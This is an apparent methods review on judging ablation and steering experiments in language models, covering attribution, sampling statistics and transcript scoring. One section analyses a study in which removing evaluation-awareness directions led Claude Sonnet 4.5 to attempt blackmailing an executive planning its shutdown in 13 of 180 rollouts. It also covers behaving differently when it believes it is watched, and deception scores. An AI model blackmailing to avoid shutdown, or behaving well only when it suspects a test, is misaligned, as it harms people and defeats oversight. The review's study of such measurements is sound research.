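For each sentence, they blocked all attention to it from later tokens, in every layer and head, while keeping the text fixed. This amounts to cutting a large group of edges at particular positions. They then measured the KL at each later token between the distributions with and without the block. The effect on a later sentence is the average of the logarithms of its tokens' KLs. Averaging logarithms keeps one extreme token from dominating. For example, a sentence whose two tokens have KLs of 0.01 and 1 scores the same as one with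 0.1 and 0.1. The results for all sentences form a table of which sentences affect which.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, using four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. Later it converted the number to 419,430 in decimal and got 19, which is correct because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Blocking sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20, had an especially strong effect on sentence 43, where it noted the conflict between the answers, and on sentence 66, where it explained the mistake. Sentence 43 in turn affected sentence 65, where the model came back to the conflict. These links are reassuring because they match what a careful reader would expect from the argument, but the example doesn't show the method finding anything a reader would miss.

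Bogdan and colleagues checked the table against a second one made by resampling. They had the model continue many times with and without a given sentence and recorded how often each later sentence reappeared in some form. The rank correlation between the two tables was positive in 19 of the 20 answers and averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But the correlation is weak enough that two researchers, each using only one of the tables, would often pick different links.

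Resampling and blocking attention should disagree somewhat, because resampling includes effects that pass through changes in the wording in between, while blocking attention holds the wording fixed. The effect that remains, which Bogdan and colleagues call direct, can still pass through other sentences. When later tokens can't attend to sentence 12, the model computes different internal values at sentence 43, and sentence 66 can attend to those. A narrower test would block attention to sentence 12 from sentence 66 alone. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that the block gives the model out-of-distribution input, since softmax shifts the missing attention to the rest of the text.

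Attention weights can be read without an intervention, but they may be a poor guide to which positions are important. Bogdan and colleagues found heads that concentrate on a few sentences, usually statements of a plan or second thoughts. The attention a sentence received from these heads had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling.

### Dividing an effect among internal features

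A position is still a coarse location, because the residual stream at each one carries many kinds of information. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses steering attribution, which divides an intervention's effect among the features at every position in a layer. The researchers steered Gemma3-27B with a direction for a concept, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

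Let s be the strength of the injection, A(f, t) the activity of feature f at position t, and L a single number read from the output, such as the score of one answer minus that of another. The effect of a slightly stronger injection on L is

∂L/∂s = Σ [∂L/∂A(f, t)] × [∂A(f, t)/∂s] + remainder,

summed over all features and positions in one layer. In each term, ∂A/∂s measures how much the injection changes the feature, and ∂L/∂A measures how much the feature changes the output. The remainder covers whatever the features fail to capture of the residual stream. An invented example shows why the researchers multiply the two:

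| Feature | Change per unit of injection | Effect on output per unit of feature | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds strongly, but later layers ignore it | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Matters to the answer, but the injection doesn't reach it | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Responds a little and matters | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Ranking features by response alone, or by effect on the output alone, would put the wrong feature on top. In a real case from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a trained vector made the model better at reporting injections. The features that responded most to the vector related to function words and punctuation, but decoding it towards the output gave "YES".

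The sum must be taken over what the paper calls a complete cut, a set of values that all of the injection's influence passes through and that don't feed into one another. All the features of the residual stream in one layer, together with the remainder, form such a cut. Adding up contributions from several layers would count the same influence more than once. For example, in the earlier model with components A and B, A's total effect of −8 already includes the −6 that goes through B.

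Derivatives describe only small changes, so the researchers also average over the whole range of strengths:

importance of A(f, t) = (1/ΔL) × ∫ [∂L/∂A(f, t)] × [∂A(f, t)/∂s] ds, from zero to full strength,

where ΔL is the total change in L. To see what the integral adds, imagine a feature that falls from 1 to 0 as s goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 0. At strength 4 its derivative is zero, and the first formula would give it no credit even though the injection has switched it off completely. The integral includes the fall.

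Among the MLP blocks, layer 45's contributed most, and the largest contribution within it came from a feature that promotes the answer "No" and becomes less active under injection. Replacing that block's output with its mean value from runs without injection lowered the rate of detected injections from 39.0 to 24.2 percent, the largest drop for any layer. Because this ablation doesn't rely on gradients, it is a fairly independent check on the layer's importance, though not on that of each feature in the attribution.

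The formula works for ablation if h(s) = h − s (h · v) v, where s is the fraction of the direction removed and runs from 0 to 1. L can be the log-probability of a particular token in the fixed text, which links a changed word to the features and positions that changed it. The choice of L determines which change the formula explains, and the features that change an adjective may be unrelated to those that change a verdict.

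The paper also maps importance over token positions, using fixed target answers. The words that mark whose turn it is in the conversation had strong values in the middle and late layers. This resembles Im and colleagues' result for indents and blank lines, and suggests that models may gather information at structural tokens more generally. But the map uses only ∂L/∂A, the half of the formula that can rank a feature highly even when the intervention does not change it.

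### A fixed text belongs to one condition

If the baseline model wrote the fixed text, the ablated model may be reading sentences it would never have produced, so its probabilities there are weak evidence of how it writes. The text also won't contain any phrase that only the ablated model uses. Im and colleagues dealt with this by running the answers from both prompts, and an ablation study can do the same with one or more transcripts from each condition.

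Scoring only the baseline's transcripts can also mislead, because any intervention that changes the distribution, however irrelevant, makes the baseline's words less likely on average. On text sampled from the baseline model, the average log-probability difference is −KL, which is never above zero. In the toy case it is −0.090, while on text sampled from the ablated model the average is +0.093. A researcher could mistake the drop on baseline text for damage specific to the text's subject. Only a comparison between kinds of token, or between the real intervention and a control, can show that the change concerns particular content.

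Large log-probability differences can also have almost no effect on the text a model writes. If an ablation raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the difference is 2.3 nats, far more than for "real" in the toy case. But the model would still write the token only about once in a thousand draws at that position, and never if the sampling program excludes unlikely tokens, as many do. A table of the tokens with the largest changes should therefore give their probabilities with and without the ablation.

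Measurements on a fixed text also miss effects that work by changing what the model writes next. Bogdan and colleagues show this with a related method. They stopped the model after each sentence, made it give a final answer at once, and measured how much each sentence shifted the answers. Calculations mattered most by this measure. When they let the model keep writing instead, plans and second thoughts mattered more, since these lead to the calculations. In the problem about binary digits, sentence 13 began the conversion to decimal that led to 19. Correct answers rose sharply at that sentence when the model could keep writing, but the forced answers didn't show the rise because the model hadn't yet done the arithmetic.

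### When a token's letter matters more than its meaning

Many studies fix the text up to a multiple-choice answer and measure only the probabilities of the answer letters. If an intervention raises the probability of "C", and C stands for "expected", the intervention seems to have made the model judge the behaviour as more expected. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference by changing what the letters stood for.

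They worked with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built steering directions from examples that used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Each direction was the average activations for the label it should favour minus those for another label. They then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. If A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, a direction that favours the meaning "expected" should raise A, while one that favours the letter C should still raise C.

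The table gives the change in the favoured answer's log-probability minus the change in the disfavoured answer's, after subtracting the same difference for random directions of equal length. The figures combine three pairs of labels and four models.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Gain by original letter | Gain by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
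| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, the gain of 4.63 nats multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 100. We can't tell from that row whether the letter or the meaning is responsible. Under all five other mappings, the gain followed the letter more than the meaning, and under two of them the intended meaning became less likely.

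Gao and colleagues then varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. The effect depended more on the label's place in its series, such as third letter or third number, than on the option's row on the page, although it was weaker with the new symbols. The part of each direction that influences the choice of letter made up 15.4 percent of the direction's squared length and retained 96.3 percent of the letter effect. The letter effect almost disappeared when they built the directions from activations just before the answer options instead of just before the answer, so the position from which a researcher takes a direction can determine what it controls.

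This result doesn't hold in every test. When symbols and order also varied, the Qwen model followed meaning more than letters, and it did the same on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are bad, ok and good, the combined results favoured meaning under all five new mappings. All these experiments used steering, so they don't show how often an ablation has the same problem. The risk seems similar if the ablated direction comes from activations just before the model outputs a letter. Reassigning the letters to check for it takes little extra work.

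Even when an effect on the probabilities of multiple-choice letters is measured correctly, it may not carry over to written answers. Gao and colleagues took published steering directions for three behaviours in two Llama-2 chat models and compared their effects on multiple-choice probabilities and open-ended answers. Three language models scored the open-ended answers, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings of 180 of them. The refusal direction strongly raised the probability of the refusing option but did not increase refusal in the written answers (−0.13 points, 95 percent interval −0.54 to +0.18). The direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic option but made the written answers 1.11 points more sycophantic. The two tests used different scales and steering strengths, so only the signs of the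 effects can be compared, not their sizes.

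## What one sample shows and what many samples show

A single transcript from each condition takes less compute to generate than a large set of rollouts and is easier to read, and it can settle some questions. If someone claims that a model never threatens people, with or without a certain direction in its residual stream, one threat in a transcript from the ablated model refutes the claim.

A pair of transcripts can't establish much more than that. Softmax gives every token some probability, so any text is possible under any condition, and seeing an output once shows only that it is not extremely rare. If the first rollout contains the behaviour, a true rate below 2 or 3 percent is hard to believe, unless somebody picked the transcript out of a larger set. The pair doesn't show that the ablation made the output more likely, since the baseline model might write the same thing just as often.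 It also doesn't show how large any increase is, or whether the increase would occur on another prompt.

### The evaluation-awareness ablation

The blackmail test mentioned in the first section is useful here because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the counts. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "threat" at some positions in the prompt, and "fake" and "fictional" at others. The last two words suggested that the model recognized the scenario as a test, and the researchers wanted to know whether this was keeping it from blackmail.

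They looked at the J-lens's top 20 words at each layer and position across six versions of the scenario and picked the tokens that clearly expressed artificiality. The list has 28 entries, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation", "mock", and fragments such as "hypoth". They then removed the corresponding directions from the residual stream at every token position throughout the workspace layers, and sampled 30 rollouts per prompt with and without the ablation.

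In 71 percent of rollouts without the ablation, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. With the ablation, it did so in 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 rollouts to 13 of 180. Gurnee and colleagues note that the model still declined to blackmail in the large majority of ablated rollouts, on ethical grounds. They conclude that awareness of being tested is one cause of the good behaviour in this scenario but not the only one.

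The fall from 71 to 3 percent is hard to interpret because the ablated directions also make the model more likely to say words like "fictional" and "simulation". With those directions removed, the model may have recognised the test in some rollouts but lacked the usual words to say so. In a separate experiment with 63 short prompts, removing a concept's direction in the late workspace layers made the model less likely to name that concept. The blackmail attempts are better evidence that the ablation changed more than the model's vocabulary.

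Gurnee and colleagues report no control ablation for this experiment in the main text or the appendix, although they report controls for several others. Without one, we can't tell how many of the 13 attempts would also have appeared after removing 28 unrelated directions. Another experiment in the same paper suggests a control matters. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles, then ablated directions for 63 ethics-related tokens and measured deception on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, but the same ablation also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. If the researchers had tested only the trained model, they would have attributed the whole rise to what the training added.

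### What the counts allow

A rate measured on a sample is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. For a count out of n rollouts with observed rate p, the 95 percent Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The better-known interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for rare behaviour. When 0 of 180 rollouts contain a blackmail attempt, both ends of the interval are zero, as if 180 rollouts were enough to prove that the model never attempts blackmail. The table also includes a related test on the blackmail prompt, in which the researchers suppressed a single sparse-autoencoder feature that the J-lens associates with "fake" and "fraud".

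| Measure | Count | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts blackmail, baseline | 0 of 180 | 0% | 0% to 2.1% |
| Attempts blackmail, ablated | 13 of 180 | 7.2% | 4.3% to 12.0% |
| Calls the scenario a test, baseline | 28 of 50 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| Calls the scenario a test, feature suppressed | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |

If the unmodified model made an attempt in 2 percent of rollouts, a set of 180 rollouts would still contain no attempts about 2.6 percent of the time. The ablation could therefore have raised the rate from 2 percent instead of from zero, which would mean that the unmodified model already makes some attempts.

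If a behaviour has rate r, the chance that n independent rollouts show it at least once is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 7.2 percent of rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 53 percent in ten rollouts and 89 percent in thirty. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 40 rollouts. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of rollouts, it takes 299.

Large effects are easier to see. If stated awareness appears in 71 percent of baseline transcripts and 3 percent of ablated ones, a random pair will show it only in the baseline 69 percent of the time (0.71 × 0.97). But if the ablation had no effect and both rates were 71 percent, this would still happen 21 percent of the time (0.71 × 0.29). One such pair therefore gives a reader some evidence of an effect but almost no information about its size.

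If the ablation made no difference and all 360 rollouts were independent, the 13 attempts would be equally likely to fall in any 13 of them. The probability that all 13 would fall in the ablated half and none in the other is about 1 in 10,000.

### Why 180 rollouts are not 180 cases

That calculation treats the rollouts as interchangeable, but they came from only six prompts. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. Once a prompt is fixed, its rollouts are independent draws from the model, and each prompt contributed 30 rollouts to each condition. So the evidence that the ablation raised the rate on these six prompts is about as strong as the calculation suggests.

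For a claim about blackmail scenarios in general, the prompts are the sample. Thirty rollouts on one prompt share all of its details, and if one detail makes blackmail unusually tempting, it does so in all thirty. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. With m rollouts per prompt, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative is roughly

total rollouts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

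where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two rollouts on the same prompt. For 180 rollouts in groups of 30, this gives 180 when ρ is 0, about 73 when it is 0.05, about 26 when it is 0.2, and 6 when it is 1.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that estimates this from the data. A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if the experiment were repeated with a new sample. Miller's clustered version adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster before squaring them:

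SE = (1/n) × √(Σ (sum of deviations in cluster c)²), summed over all clusters.

Deviations in the same direction add up, so a cluster in which every score is high contributes heavily to the clustered standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, while the ordinary formula gave 0.44. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, the clustered standard error was almost twice the ordinary one.

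The text of the blackmail study gives only the pooled counts, with the rate for each prompt plotted in a figure. Two invented ways of dividing 13 attempts among six prompts show how much the division matters:

| Attempts on each prompt, out of 30 | Average rise | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 | 7.2 points | 2.3 | 1.2 to 13.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 11 | 7.2 points | 6.0 | −8.2 to 22.6 |

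From the second row, a researcher could say that the ablation leads to blackmail on one prompt, but could hardly predict its effect on a seventh prompt. These intervals use the six prompt-level rates and a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96, because six values give a poor estimate of their own spread. Miller's formula assumes many clusters, and with six it would also make the standard errors about 9 percent too small, separately from the error the larger multiplier corrects. The intervals are still rough because they assume a bell-shaped distribution, which six rates can't have, especially with several of them at zero.

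Some variation between prompts is due to chance. If all six had a true rate of 7.2 percent, at least one would still have no attempts in about half of such experiments. Different counts therefore don't prove that the prompts have different true rates.

### More rollouts or more prompts

Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers:

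variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n,

where n is now the number of questions and K the number of answers to each. Raising K shrinks only the second part. Suppose the true blackmail rate under ablation averages 7.2 percent and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points. Six prompts with 30 rollouts each give a standard error of about 2.8 points. Unlimited rollouts on the same six would bring it down to 2.0, but so would the original 180 rollouts divided among 60 prompts.

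Both conditions should use the same prompts, so that the researcher can subtract one rate from the other on each prompt and average the differences. Suppose the baseline rates on four prompts are 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent and the ablated rates are 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. If the researcher compares only the two averages, the standard error of the difference is 18 percentage points, and the rise of 10 points looks like noise. But the rate rises by 10 points on every prompt. Pairing helps to the extent that the same prompts score high in both conditions. That seems likely when the conditions differ only in the removal of a small part of the model, but pairing couldn't help with the blackmail counts, because the baseline rate was zero on every prompt.

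Miller also gives a formula for planning an experiment. The number of prompts needed to detect a true difference δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference between prompts, σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the average variances within a prompt under the two conditions, and K is the number of rollouts per prompt in each. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Suppose an ablation raises a rate from 10 to 15 percent, the true rise varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the variances within a prompt are 0.09 and 0.13:

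| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts needed | Total rollouts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 723 | 723 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,010 |
| 30 | 55 | 1,650 |
| Unlimited | 32 | Unlimited |

With fewer than 32 prompts, no number of rollouts is enough. When prompts are easy to write, the most efficient design is a few rollouts on each of many prompts. Blackmail scenarios take work to write, which may be why researchers often use a handful of prompts and sample each one many times.

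Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance. In one of his examples, true/false questions have probabilities of a correct answer spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. In another example, lowering the temperature also changes the average score from 67 to 75 percent.

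*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. A researcher can therefore check the whole procedure by sampling the baseline model twice and analysing the two sets as though one came from an ablated model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. It also fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. An ablation study needs the same rule before it can report that an ablation left a behaviour unchanged, because a large effect can easily fail to reach significance when there are few samples.

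### When the effect differs between inputs

An average over many prompts can hide that an intervention has opposite effects on different prompts. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), studies this for steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat. It uses 36 datasets, each with 1,000 two-choice questions about one behaviour. For example, one question tests for a preference for immediate rewards by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

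For each behaviour, Braun computed a steering vector from 250 questions. He ran each question once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the other answer, subtracted the second activation at layer 13 from the first, and averaged the differences. He then added the vector while the model read 500 other questions and measured the effect on each one:

effect = (score of matching answer − score of other answer, steered) − (the same difference, unsteered).

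The share of questions with a negative effect, which Braun calls anti-steerable questions, measures how often the vector pushes the model the wrong way. Each effect is calculated directly from the next-token scores, so drawing more answers to a question won't change the effect's sign.

Suppose a vector raises the score difference by 2 on 400 questions and lowers it by 3 on the other 100. The average effect is +1, which looks like a success, but the vector lowers the score difference on one question in five. A researcher who picked one of those questions for a demonstration would wrongly conclude that the vector lowers the score difference on average, and a thousand rollouts of that question would make the mistake look more certain.

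Braun found that steering vectors worked more reliably when the 250 activation differences behind them pointed in similar directions. In the least steerable datasets, many of these differences were nearly at right angles to the vector. He also found that seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors with clearly different directions but similar overall performance, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one wording tended to be hard with the others. The unevenness therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording. The thesis doesn't test ablation, but a direction that represents a behaviour well on some inputs and badly on others would probably give uneven results there too. An ablation study can check for this by reporting the effect on each prompt as well as the average.

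### A very small sample

An informal follow-up to *Thought Anchors* used only one mathematics problem and 12 rollouts per condition. It ablated "receiver heads", the attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, in two distilled DeepSeek models. To measure a sentence's importance, it sorted the rollouts by whether they contained a similar sentence, then compared how often the two groups reached the right answer.

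Ablating the receiver heads roughly doubled the importance of planning sentences and reduced that of calculations. Ablating random heads instead reduced the importance of nearly every kind of sentence to around zero, but planning sentences again became more important. This control suggests that the increase in planning's importance isn't specific to receiver heads.

There are too few rollouts to conclude much more. If 12 rollouts split evenly into two groups of six, a single answer changes a group's accuracy by 17 points, and the 95% Wilson interval for 3 correct out of 6 runs from 19 to 81 percent. A difference between two such groups could easily double by chance. And since there was only one problem, even thousands of rollouts wouldn't show whether the pattern holds for others.

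### Choices made after seeing the results

All these calculations assume that the researcher chose the prompts, settings and number of rollouts without looking at the results. Suppose six prompts all have a true blackmail rate of 7.2 percent, and a researcher samples 30 rollouts on each and reports the prompt with the most blackmail attempts. That prompt will have about 4 attempts on average, or 14 percent, nearly twice the true rate. Sampling it again would usually give a lower rate.

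Trying many settings causes the same problem. An ablation can cover different layers, remove different numbers of directions and use different replacement values. Three choices of layers and four of strength give 12 versions. If none has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one passes a 5 percent significance test. Versions of one ablation usually overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of prompts and reporting its effect on another, as Braun did by using separate questions to build and test each vector.

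In the blackmail experiment, Gurnee and colleagues chose the 28 tokens from the same six prompts they used for the test. This is a smaller problem than choosing the tokens whose ablation produced the most blackmail, because they selected tokens by what the J-lens listed and by meaning, and the directions came from a thousand unrelated texts. But the list fits the particular ways these six prompts look artificial. On a seventh prompt, the model might represent the artificiality through words that aren't on the list, and the ablation could have a weaker effect.

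The transcripts a paper prints are a selection too. An example of blackmail has to come from one of the 13 ablated rollouts that contain an attempt, so it doesn't show what happens in the other 167. For the questions about experience, Gurnee and colleagues also print 50 randomly chosen responses from each condition, so readers can judge what is typical.

The decision to stop sampling can bias a result even when the researcher discards nothing. A researcher might draw ablated rollouts until the first blackmail attempt, then report one attempt out of however many rollouts it took. With a true rate of 7.2 percent, the reported rate will average about 20 percent, because attempts that happen to come early produce very high figures. Checking for significance along the way causes a similar problem. When there is no effect, a researcher who tests at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches,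 and stops at the first significant result, will still find one about 14 percent of the time. Fixing the number of rollouts in advance avoids both problems. If a pilot run suggested the hypothesis, its rollouts should stay out of the final count.

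## Reading transcripts and scoring them

After sampling the rollouts, a researcher can read the transcripts and describe what changed in words, which gives qualitative evidence. For quantitative evidence, the researcher can define a property, score every transcript on whether or how strongly it has that property, and compare the scores across conditions.

Reading can reveal changes that nobody thought to measure. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), participants who compared sets of model outputs did so mostly by looking through them, which one participant called an "impression test". Some needed a handful of outputs and others needed hundreds. One participant pointed out that a model asked for stories about a boy and his pet might write many different plots, but always about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether such stories count as similar depends on whether plots or names matter. Researchers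 have to decide that before they can score the stories, and they usually discover the question by reading.

Scoring shows how general and how large a change is, and it can detect differences too small to notice by reading a few pairs of transcripts. For example, in an experiment described below, at least one language symptom appeared in 59.4 percent of responses after damage to MLP blocks and in 56.8 percent after damage to attention.

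*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, uses both kinds of evidence in its rhyme-planning experiments. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In a further test on 25 poems, the injected word ended the line in about 70 percent of cases.

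The displayed couplet shows that the words leading up to the ending changed too, which a count of final words would miss. But the intervention often fails, which readers can see from the count and not from an example chosen because it worked. Checking the final word also takes no judgment, whereas most properties of longer texts are harder to score.

### From a flatter register to a score

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* followed up on the flatter register described in the first section by studying experiential language. Claude Sonnet 4.5's register also became flatter when it narrated its stream of consciousness with the J-space ablated.

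To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 make three separate yes-or-no judgments about the experiential language in each response. The score is their average:

score = (j(1) + j(2) + j(3)) / 3, where each j is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

A single response can therefore score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An average of 2/3 over many responses could mean that every response passed two of the judgments, or that two thirds of the responses passed all three and the rest passed none. For Sonnet 4.5, the appendix also gives the results for each judgment.

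The main test used five stream-of-consciousness prompts according to the text, but six according to a figure caption. The controls changed the residual stream by the same amount as the J-space ablation, at the same layers and token positions, but in other directions.

| Model | With the J-space ablated | With a control of matched size |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Score falls dramatically | Score stays near baseline |
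| Opus 4.5 | Score falls dramatically | Score stays near baseline |
| Opus 4.6 | Score falls dramatically | Score stays near baseline |
| Haiku 4.5 | Text loses coherence before its register changes | Not part of the main comparison |

The finding did not extend to Haiku, the smallest of the four models. The researchers found no strength of ablation that changed its tone while leaving the text intact.

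For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also tried controls that more closely resemble the J-space ablation. Each uses a collection of vectors unrelated to the J-lens, such as the model's own activations on ordinary text or the directions of sparse-autoencoder features. At every position, the program finds the one or ten vectors that align best with the residual stream and weakens the activations along them. In one version, the researchers first removed the strongest J-lens components from the vectors so that the control would be less likely to suppress part of the J-space.

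The score also fell when the researchers asked the model directly about its experience, though less than it did for the narrations. Each conversation opened with a turn that encouraged the model to speak candidly, and the researchers used 42 combinations of opening and question.

The score also fell on prompts that asked the model to describe what another person was feeling, such as someone who had just opened a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. Gurnee and colleagues describe the ablated responses as still detailed and still about the person, but closer to event logs than to descriptions of experience. Readers need this description as well as the score, because the score shows only that experiential language became rarer, not what replaced it.

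A flat text might also come from a model that has become worse at writing in general. To check this, the researchers had the models write short stories and had Opus 4.6 grade them from 0 to 10 for overall craft. Ablation lowered the stories' quality only modestly and still reduced their experiential language. But the quality score also depends partly on how flat the prose is. Its rubric describes a story that deserves 10 as "vivid, controlled, satisfying" and one that deserves 5 as "competent but flat", so an ablation that only flattened the prose should still lower the score somewhat.

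J-space ablation harmed sonnets more than short stories. On the paper's fourteen tasks, it brought Sonnet 4.5's sonnet-writing score well below that of the unablated Haiku 4.5. The two results may be compatible, because some of the ablations in those tasks covered wider bands of layers, and a sonnet has formal rules that a short story lacks. Still, the story check can't rule out damage to other kinds of writing.

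The choice of grader also leaves some doubt, because Opus 4.6 was one of the models under test and so graded text from ablated and unablated copies of itself. If it has a habitual way of writing about experience, it may recognise that style more readily than others. Readers can check some of its judgments against the randomly drawn Sonnet 4.5 responses in the appendix, which are coloured by how many of the three judgments were yes.

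### Symptoms in damaged models

A researcher who doesn't know what an ablation will do can score many properties at once. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, by Roll, Kries and colleagues, takes its list of properties from medicine. Aphasia is a loss of language ability, often after a stroke, and clinicians describe it by symptoms such as broken grammar or getting stuck on a word.

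Roll and colleagues damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time, in five models of about a billion parameters each from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They set each weight in the matrix to zero with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Besides the four matrices in each attention block, they targeted three in each MLP block, called gate (G), up (U) and down (D). In these models, an MLP block computes

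MLP(h) = D [f(G h) × (U h)],

where f is a fixed function with f(0) = 0 and the multiplication is entry by entry.

Each damaged model responded to 20 prompts with up to 80 tokens, choosing the most likely token at each step. The prompts asked for connected text, tested comprehension of words and sentences, or asked the model to repeat something. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each of 21 symptoms was present. Earlier work compared this scoring method with human experts on 561 texts written by people and models. The full dataset has 112,426 scored outputs from 2,528 different lesions, and the main analysis uses the 44,527 that remained after duplicates were merged.

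Damage to MLP blocks and damage to attention led to different mixtures of symptoms. These symptoms were more common after MLP damage:

| Symptom | Excess over attention damage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 2.20 |
| Stock phrases and automatisms | 1.70 |
| Off-topic | 1.58 |
| Getting stuck on earlier words or ideas | 1.23 |
| Short and simplified utterances | 0.92 |
| Target unclear | 0.87 |

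To compare whole profiles, the researchers used the distance

δ = √(Σ (rate after MLP damage − rate after attention damage)²), summed over all symptoms.

The distance was 3.73 points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.45 to 5.66. The six differences in the table alone give 3.65, so the other fifteen symptoms add very little. The paper describes attention damage as disproportionately affecting phonology and fluency, but that tendency must be slight in absolute terms. The distance rose to 8.05 when the damage removed a matrix completely.

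Damaging the query matrix had similar effects to damaging the key matrix, and the same was true of the value and output matrices. Roll and colleagues tentatively suggest that this reflects the division of labour inside attention, but part of the similarity follows from the arithmetic. If either the query or the key matrix is all zeros, every attention score is zero and the head attends equally to all the positions it can see. If either the value or the output matrix is all zeros, the attention block adds nothing to the residual stream. Similarly, the MLP block adds nothing if G, U or D is all zeros. So the seven complete lesions in a layer have only three distinct effects, and lesions in the same group must produce the same text, apart from rounding. Only partial damage can distinguish the matrices within a group.

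The kind of problem also depended on which layers were damaged. Damage to early layers led disproportionately to problems with grammar and meaning, while damage to late-middle layers led to more phonological and fluency problems.

The broad contrast between attention and MLP damage remained when the researchers compared outputs of similar length, used a different model as the scorer, or replaced the scoring model with a simple rule-based program, so it doesn't seem to come from the scorer. It went in the same direction in all five models and on 18 of the 20 prompts. But the results for individual symptoms depended on the scorer, so the claim that the two kinds of damage differ is much better supported than any single row of the table.

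By reading the outputs, the researchers noticed that damage to the gate matrix often left only punctuation or a repeated function word such as "the". The rates of the 21 symptoms didn't clearly show this, because the list came from human patients, and people with aphasia presumably don't answer in strings of punctuation.

A score can also miss damage that is too mild for its categories. In a model with seven billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but it may still have changed word choice or tone, because the symptom list has no entry for changes that leave a text healthy by clinical standards. When the researchers damaged several layers at once, zeroing a quarter of the gate weights led to repetition loops in 41 percent of responses, compared with 2 percent for the same damage to the key matrices.

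### When different scores give different answers

Whether damaged models resemble people with aphasia depends partly on what researchers count. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with and without aphasia, for the same symptoms as the models' text. Some lesions produced text closer to certain types of aphasia than other lesions did. But the people and the models differed greatly in the number and proportions of their symptoms.

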